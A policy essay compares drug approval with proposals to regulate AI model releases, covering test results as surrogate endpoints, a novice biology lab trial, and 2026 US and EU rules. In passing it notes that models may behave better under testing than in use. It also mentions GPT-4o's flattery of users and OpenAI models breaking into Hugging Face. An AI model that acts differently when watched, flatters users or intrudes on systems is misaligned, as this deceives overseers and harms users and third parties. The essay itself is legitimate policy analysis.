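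Nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the worst AI harms, and some may be harms nobody has imagined. Toxicologists, by contrast, have studied drug-induced liver damage for decades and know what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use, for instance if its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that resemble tests.

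Third, a regulator may not see the tests. A developer might show it some results and withhold others, or another company might modify the model after the regulator has examined it. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that nothing similar exists for AI. They also note that drug regulation is weak after approval. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of the 85 study commitments attached to drugs that the FDA approved in 2008.

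Finally, a country that approves a useless drug mostly harms its own patients, but a dangerous model developed under weak rules can do damage anywhere. National approval therefore protects people less well from dangerous models than from bad drugs, although Carpenter and Ezell think governments could detect the largest training runs by how much computing power they use.

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval regulation is impossible. The US drug law of 1906 only let the government act against products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became compulsory in 1962. Rules for AI could develop similarly, from registration and incident reports towards something stricter. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the most severe risks, if they materialise, may create conditions that are hard to escape.

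Most of these objections apply equally to relying on deployment evidence. If nobody can say which versions of a model count as the same product, officials will have as much trouble combining incident reports as combining test results. A developer that can withhold its test results can also withhold its deployment logs. But approval regulation might encourage good behaviour more effectively for AI than for drugs, because a developer that launches several models a year would need approval again within months.

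### What is easier with a hosted model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can search records of the model's conversations for as long as it keeps them. If a user reports that the model gave dangerous advice about a medicine, the developer can look for every similar answer that week. Drug companies lack such records, and FDA's reports of side effects depend on a doctor or patient noticing a problem, suspecting the drug and reporting it. But the developer's records contain only what people typed and what the model did, so they do not show whether someone followed the advice or what happened next.

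The developer can also change the model for every user at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, whereas FDA had to rely on warnings to doctors and on companies' cooperation to get failed drugs out of use.

Gradual access limits the damage a fault does before someone notices it. Suppose a service has 100 million daily users, a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day, and the developer takes three days to find it. The fault harms about 3,000 people if everyone has the new version, but only about 30 if 1% of users have it. The early stage is informative only if the first users resemble the later ones. Developers often begin with selected organisations they trust, such as banks and software companies. These are the users least likely to attempt a crime, so a month without incidents among them reveals little about what criminals will do.

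Developers can also run randomised tests far larger than most drug trials. Makena's PROLONG trial had 1,708 women. With a million users in each group, a difference between 1,000 cases of a recorded problem in one group and 1,200 in the other would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But a large test does not help if the developer records the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

All four tools work best on harms that are common, visible and quick, which are also the harms developers can most easily reverse. They help much less with a single concealed act.

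### Tests as surrogate endpoints

Developers cannot ethically release a dangerous model to see how many people it harms, so they use the results of capability and safety tests as surrogate endpoints. Capability tests measure whether a model could help someone do harm, for instance by answering difficult questions about viruses. Safety tests measure how the model behaves, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests.

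When a capability test exaggerates a model's danger, the developer takes unnecessary precautions, which cost money and inconvenience honest users but harm few people directly. In medicine, by contrast, patients get a useless drug when a surrogate endpoint overstates its benefit. For some years developers could also rely on low scores, because a model that knew less virology than a virologist was unlikely to be much help to a terrorist.

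Low scores on biology benchmarks once helped companies rule out danger, but models now beat experts on most of those benchmarks. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR. High scores don't show whether a person with no training could use a model's knowledge in a laboratory.

### The trial with 153 novices

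Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless type of virus that gene therapies such as Elevidys also use. Participants received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

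Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be chance, and too few people finished for the trial to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, while subject specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With the actual numbers, the trial had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% would take at least 250 people per group.

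The partial results were more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing human cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. The estimate is consistent with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but probably excludes a very large benefit.

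The participants' behaviour partly explains the gap between the models' test scores and these results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences, and a novice may not recognise the errors. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. However, people who used AI more did not do noticeably better at growing cells.

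The trial could overstate or understate the risk of a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and models that developers have since surpassed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

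### How far the test scores carried over

Together with other studies, the trial allows a rough check of the surrogate, from the test furthest from a real attack to the closest.

| What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| The model alone, on virology troubleshooting questions | o3 did better than 94% of experts |
| Novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
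| Novices on a typical laboratory task | 1.42 times as likely to succeed with AI (0.74–2.62) |
| Novices completing the core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |

The second row comes from a 2026 study described in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. The studies used different people and tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the measured advantage is smaller for laboratory work than for work on a screen. Similarly, cancer drugs have often helped patients less than their effects on surrogate endpoints suggested.

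Even success in the laboratory is only an intermediate step towards an attack, and estimating how much it raises the risk of one takes judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold advantage from AI in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of the risk moved closer together after they saw the 2025 results and one another's forecasts. This agreement is useful to officials who must make decisions, but the same group had overestimated how much AI would help the novices.

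The Hugging Face break-in suggests that hacking tests may predict real harm better than biology tests do, because an attack on a computer requires no manual skill and a practice target can be nearly identical to a real one. Hacking tests may therefore resemble viral load, a lab measure that predicts how patients with HIV will fare.

The evidence on how well safety tests predict real outcomes comes mostly from a few models, such as GPT-4o and Fable 5, whose problems came to light after release despite the testing. Nobody appears to have checked these tests against real outcomes across many models, as HIV researchers did for viral load across many trials.

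A developer could similarly record, for each new version, the share of dangerous requests the model refused before release and the rate of confirmed misuse afterwards. After ten or twenty versions, it would know whether refusal rates predicted confirmed misuse. The comparison would leave out undetected misuse. Frequent releases make most studies of AI harder, but they would make this one quicker.

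### Forty-eight months and seven weeks

The confirmatory drug trials that the US inspector general counted as complete took 48 months on average. On Epoch AI's index, 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. At seven weeks each, about 30 models would lead the index during one average drug trial.

The index somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because it counts any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. People also keep using a model after it has lost the lead. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, long enough for a study of a year or more. But OpenAI updated it repeatedly, so such a study would not have examined one fixed product.

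Even the novice trial was slow by this standard. It took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and it cost $1.9 million. During its eight weeks, developers launched four new frontier models, according to METR. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to the AI group partway through. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session. By then, at least four newer models had taken the lead, according to Epoch AI's scores. In September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still cited the trial as evidence of what novices can do in a laboratory.

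A drug trial stays useful because the molecule stays the same. A result about an AI model stays useful only if it also holds for later models, and some results are more likely to hold than others. If mid-2025 models had clearly helped novices, later ones would very probably help them too, because models' scientific ability has kept rising. In fact they helped only modestly, and any new release could make that finding out of date. It is harder to predict whether results about a model's behaviour will hold, because behaviour can get worse as ability improves, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

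## Proposals for conditional release of AI models

In 2026, American politicians and researchers argued over whether developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies must, even though a finding about an AI model can go out of date within months. Most of them focused on a single decision to allow or block a release. They gave much less attention to conditional release, in which a developer may release a model early but must provide evidence afterwards and can lose its permission if it doesn't.

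### The case for proof before release

In April, Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software. In early May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order for such models. Developers would release them "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. The White House soon softened its position. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, said the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and President Trump's order of 2 June left government testing voluntary.

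The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposed FDA-style oversight for the large general models that other companies build on. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, revived the idea on a podcast in October 2026. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that convincing the FDA takes a drug company "about $1 billion worth of work" and that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In November, he called for an international authority to which companies would submit evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible harms before marketing it, according to Libnanews' *AI*.

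Hinton bases his case on a conflict of interest. A developer knows its model better than anyone else, but it also wants to launch before its competitors and currently decides for itself when the model is ready.

In his memo for Third Way, Sexton argues for compulsory vetting in more detail. He notes that the United States checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a developer can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. He also has a good answer to people who fear giving the government a veto over new models. Officials used such a veto, without a published standard, when they had Fable 5 switched off. A law could at least make them judge models on evidence and treat companies alike.

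Sexton would give the work either to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests models, or to private auditors with a government licence. CAISI would need to grow a great deal, because its whole budget of $15 million a year would pay for only about eight studies like the trial with 153 novices. Sexton wants at least $100 million.

### The case against it

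Castro argues against requiring approval before release in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Developers build models in months, he says, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) likewise blames the FDA for holding back promising medicines. People seldom notice such losses because nobody can name the patients a delayed drug would have saved or the security flaws a delayed model would have found.

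Castro also doubts that approval would keep dangerous abilities from criminals, who could download models that foreign developers publish. Models with public weights trail the best private models by roughly seven or eight months on Epoch AI's scores. A review of a few weeks could therefore still give defenders useful time to repair their software, while a year-long review would mostly delay American products.

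Some opponents think requiring approval would be unconstitutional. American courts are hostile to prior restraint, in which the government blocks speech before anyone has heard it, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a drug-style approval process for tools that generate speech looks much like prior restraint. The argument seems strong for a chatbot's political opinions but is weaker for a model that breaks into other people's computers, because hacking is more conduct than speech.

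The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to approve releases for political ends. Castro, writing while the White House was still considering its order, warned that the administration's dispute with Anthropic would have looked very different if officials could easily hold up all the company's releases. Within weeks, officials used a June order to hold up two of its models, without any approval law. Londoño, of the Cato Institute, who also opposes approval before release, criticised it too. The June order therefore supports Castro's distrust of officials, but also Sexton's view that they can abuse their power without a licensing system. Whether a statute would restrain them more than the present lack of one depends on how Congress writes it.

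The two sides are closer on evidence after release than they seem. In their reported remarks, Hassett and Hinton discussed only proof before release, and Financial Express' *‘Same as pharma’* describes Hinton as opposed to releasing models first and dealing with serious safety problems later. Sexton wants oversight to continue after release, because clearing a model is "an assessment, not a scientific fact". Castro prefers government testing by agreement and, like Sexton, wants Congress to give CAISI more money. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* favours information-sharing and a rapid response to concrete threats. But none of them proposes requiring developers to complete a specific study by a set date, which is the central condition of accelerated approval.

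### What the rules already require

The EU has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers do not need approval, but those whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, also send the European Commission a report by the time they release a model. They normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers and make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

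American states have mostly required disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state can seek fines but has no power under this law to withdraw a model. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois legislature has passed its own bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

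The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It borrows much from California, including the requirement of a report at release. Large developers would also need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess them at least every six months. The assessments would cover models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

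| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Dated duty to produce evidence | Power to withdraw a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | In force | None, since testing is voluntary | None, though officials used export controls against Fable 5 |
| California's frontier law | In force | Report at release, incidents within 15 days | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Report at release and regular updates, under the voluntary code | Yes |
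| FRONTIER Act | Before Congress | Report at release, yearly audit, outside assessment every six months | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress | Incidents within 15 days | Yes, after certain incidents |

None of these duties resembles a confirmatory trial, in which a drug company has to answer a question that the regulator set in advance. In a safety report, a developer describes what it knows at the time. The FRONTIER Act's test for a model is whether its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, much like the EU's test for drugs, but no provision explicitly requires anyone to check later whether the benefits occurred.

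The outside assessments would also start slowly, and the first might well come a year and a half or more after the bill became law. The government would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an assessor.

Sexton mainly criticizes the bill for never requiring anyone to decide, before release, whether to block a model. The bill's future is also uncertain. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In November, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that Obernolte had not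 agreed to the changes.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, and some want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed banning the release of superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Trump remains president, and the firm expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

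### The two gates in *Certified Safe*

The most detailed approval scheme comes from *Certified Safe* (2024), which takes its model from the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. It would apply to any model that a company plans to train with more than some large amount of computing power, and it works in four steps:

1. Before training, the company applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will progress and shows that its safety and security measures are in place.
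2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists what the model must satisfy for release, and the company plans an experiment for each item.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating how the company may release it and which safety measures must continue afterwards.

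The gate before training is the scheme's best feature. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before any regulator would have considered them for release, so a rule that starts at release would have come too late. The gate could also give a regulator time to prepare the tests before a model is finished.

Yet supporters and opponents of approval draw opposite lessons from aviation. *Certified Safe* notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2022, over millions of flights a year, while Castro points to the years that certification takes. Both points are fair. Aircraft certification works partly because engineers know how aircraft fail and because approved designs change little. The scheme's third step needs equally reliable experiments for AI, and *Certified Safe* lists the difficulty of creating them as one of its five main problems. Another is that a company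 might use a finished model internally without permission.

The scheme also provides less than drug law does for learning about a model after release. A company would have to maintain its safety measures, but the outline doesn't require it to complete any study by a set date. This omission matters because the second gate could miss problems, and tests before release have already missed some as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery.

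### A study that has started, with a date and an owner

The best-supported remedy for slow confirmation of a drug's benefit is to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval. Cancer drugs whose trials were already running reached full approval about 2.8 years sooner than those whose trials were not. For AI, a developer that wanted to release a more companionable chatbot could first recruit 20,000 volunteers and assign them at random to the new version or the old one. It would then measure loneliness and dependence after six months. Makena and Ocaliva show that starting a trial before approval is not enough, so the developer should finish recruiting before the general release.

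Nobody in the 2026 debate seems to have proposed releasing AI models under exactly the terms of conditional drug approval. The closest suggestion came from the member of the novice-trial team who wrote for METR. That person would accept slow studies after release if the developer could still tighten its safeguards.

The main objection is that the developer would replace the model before the study ended, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 after eleven weeks. One answer is to study a design choice that lasts longer than a model. Some volunteers could use the company's ordinary chatbot while others use a version that always encourages them to spend time with friends, and the company could update both during the study. The study would provide less evidence about any one model, but the result would still be useful when the next one came out.

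A study also needs a due date and an owner, and midodrine's had no owner after Shire left the market. A public register could name, for every study:

- the question and the way the developer will measure the answer;
- the result that would count as failure;
- the date on which the answer is due;
- the company responsible, with a rule that the duty passes to any buyer of the model.

The FRONTIER Act contains parts of this. It would require large developers to register, name contacts and renew the registration when a frontier model changes hands, but the register would not list studies.

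A developer that controls the register's wording could choose a question whose answer it already knows. FDORA addressed this problem for drugs by requiring FDA to specify the conditions of the trial by the day of approval. An AI regulator would need the same power, and staff who can tell a hard question from an easy one. Models with public weights pose another problem, because the original developer can study only its own version. Due dates also need enforcement, since many drug companies have missed theirs.

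### Public progress reports

Drug companies must send FDA a progress report about every 180 days, and FDA's public database allowed researchers to count the overdue studies. The EU's code and the FRONTIER Act independently set about the same interval for AI. That is probably too long, because if each leading model held the lead for seven weeks, nearly four would take the lead between reports. The FRONTIER Act would partly make up for this by requiring assessors to report within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds.

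Developers object that detailed reports help attackers and competitors, and the bill lets them remove trade secrets and security details from the published version. They can reasonably withhold a description of how someone defeated a safeguard, but these concerns are a poor reason to hide whether a study is late or how many people have joined it. A public list of those facts would have settled the uncertainty over Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing safety report.

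### Permission that expires

Midodrine is the best example from drug regulation of why conditional approvals should have an expiry date. Under European rules, its makers would have had to apply every year to keep it on sale, but in the United States it has been sold for 30 years without confirmation of its benefit. Ataluren shows that expiry dates can fail too, because it stayed on sale while officials reconsidered whether to renew its approval.

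Sexton proposes that decisions to release or block an AI model should be temporary and as reversible as possible. The FRONTIER Act sets time limits on suspensions but not on a developer's freedom to release. A suspended model would therefore return to the market if officials did nothing, whereas a conditionally approved drug in Europe would leave the market if its maker did nothing.

A fuller version of conditional release would let a developer offer a new function for six months, after which it would switch off automatically unless the developer had delivered the promised evidence. The function would stay off while officials considered a late application, unlike the drug ataluren, which stayed on the market while regulators reviewed it. The permission would have to cover an ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human guidance, rather than a particular version of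 a model. Otherwise, a developer could restart the six months by releasing a new version under a new name.

Customers who relied on the function for their work would object, as GPT-4o's users did when OpenAI retired it. The disruption would be smaller if only the function lapsed and the rest of the model kept working. Customers would also know the expiry date from the start, unlike GPT-4o's users.

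### Limited access until the evidence comes

Both supporters and opponents of an FDA for AI support staged release. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also calls early access for defenders reasonable. Anthropic released Mythos this way, and OpenAI did the same with Astra's hacking functions. The closest drug precedent is Medicare's rule on aducanumab, which restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials. The rule limited the harm, but Biogen then abandoned the drug's confirmatory trial.

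Limited access produces evidence only if the developer uses it to answer a question. For example, OpenAI could have announced that it would widen access to Astra's hacking functions after 500 organisations had used them for three months, if outside investigators had confirmed no more than a stated number of serious misuses. It would also have had to admit some ordinary customers, chosen at random, so that the first users resembled the later ones.

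The main objection is that officials who decide which companies count as trusted can reward friends and punish critics, and that smaller firms without contacts in Washington may wait longest. Publishing the criteria and holding a lottery among those who meet them would reduce that power, although no lottery could safely include people who might be planning an attack.

### Fast withdrawal

Under FDORA, the FDA withdrew Pepaxto's approval far more quickly than it had withdrawn Makena's. AI models can be taken offline within hours, so the harder task with them is to combine speed with fair procedure.

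The FRONTIER Act has the most careful design. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding on current facts.

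Each order would have to state what would end it, which the government never told the public in Fable 5's case. The Secretary would also have to justify the order with evidence, whereas in drug law the burden falls on the company, as it did on Covis in the Makena case. Putting the burden on the Secretary makes sense for a sudden suspension based on suspicion, but less sense when a developer has failed to deliver evidence it promised. The bill does not allow a suspension for that reason, or for slow harms such as dependence.

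According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), these orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the export-control order against Anthropic, but officials could still try to justify such an order on other grounds, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

The simpler AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, met neither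 condition. The FRONTIER Act's orders could apply to a model like the one involved, because they cover development and internal use.

The main objection to all these powers is still that they could be abused for political ends. Sexton shares this concern, noting that leaving the decision to a cabinet member exposes it to politics. The FRONTIER Act would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order except on constitutional grounds, so a developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered the evidence. Orders also cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded.

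### Limits on revenue

Companies often earn as much while a trial runs late as they would if it were on time. Medicare's refusal to pay for most use of aducanumab is the only strong example among drugs of a limit on that income, and it was too severe to produce the missing trial. Nobody in the 2026 debate seems to have proposed a similar limit for AI, and the bills rely on fines. Under the FRONTIER Act, the fine for a late report could be up to $1 million a day, but a developer that only just qualified as one of the largest would have averaged about $4.6 million a day in revenue, and the leading companies earn far more.

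A milder limit might work better than Medicare's. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a month from a new model and pays a fifth of that into a locked account until it publishes a study due after six months. If it publishes on time, it gets back the full $60 million, whatever the study finds. It loses a tenth of that sum for each month of delay. The developer keeps most of its revenue, so it can still afford the study, and it has no financial reason to drag out a study that is going badly.

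It is hard to determine how much revenue one model brings in. A ChatGPT subscription covers several models and other tools, so a developer could attribute most of the price to the other products. A regulator could instead hold back a share of all subscription income, but a company would then have a large sum withheld over a late study of a minor feature. Small developers would also suffer more than large ones, as Woodcock feared for Sarepta, because they can't easily borrow against money in a locked account.
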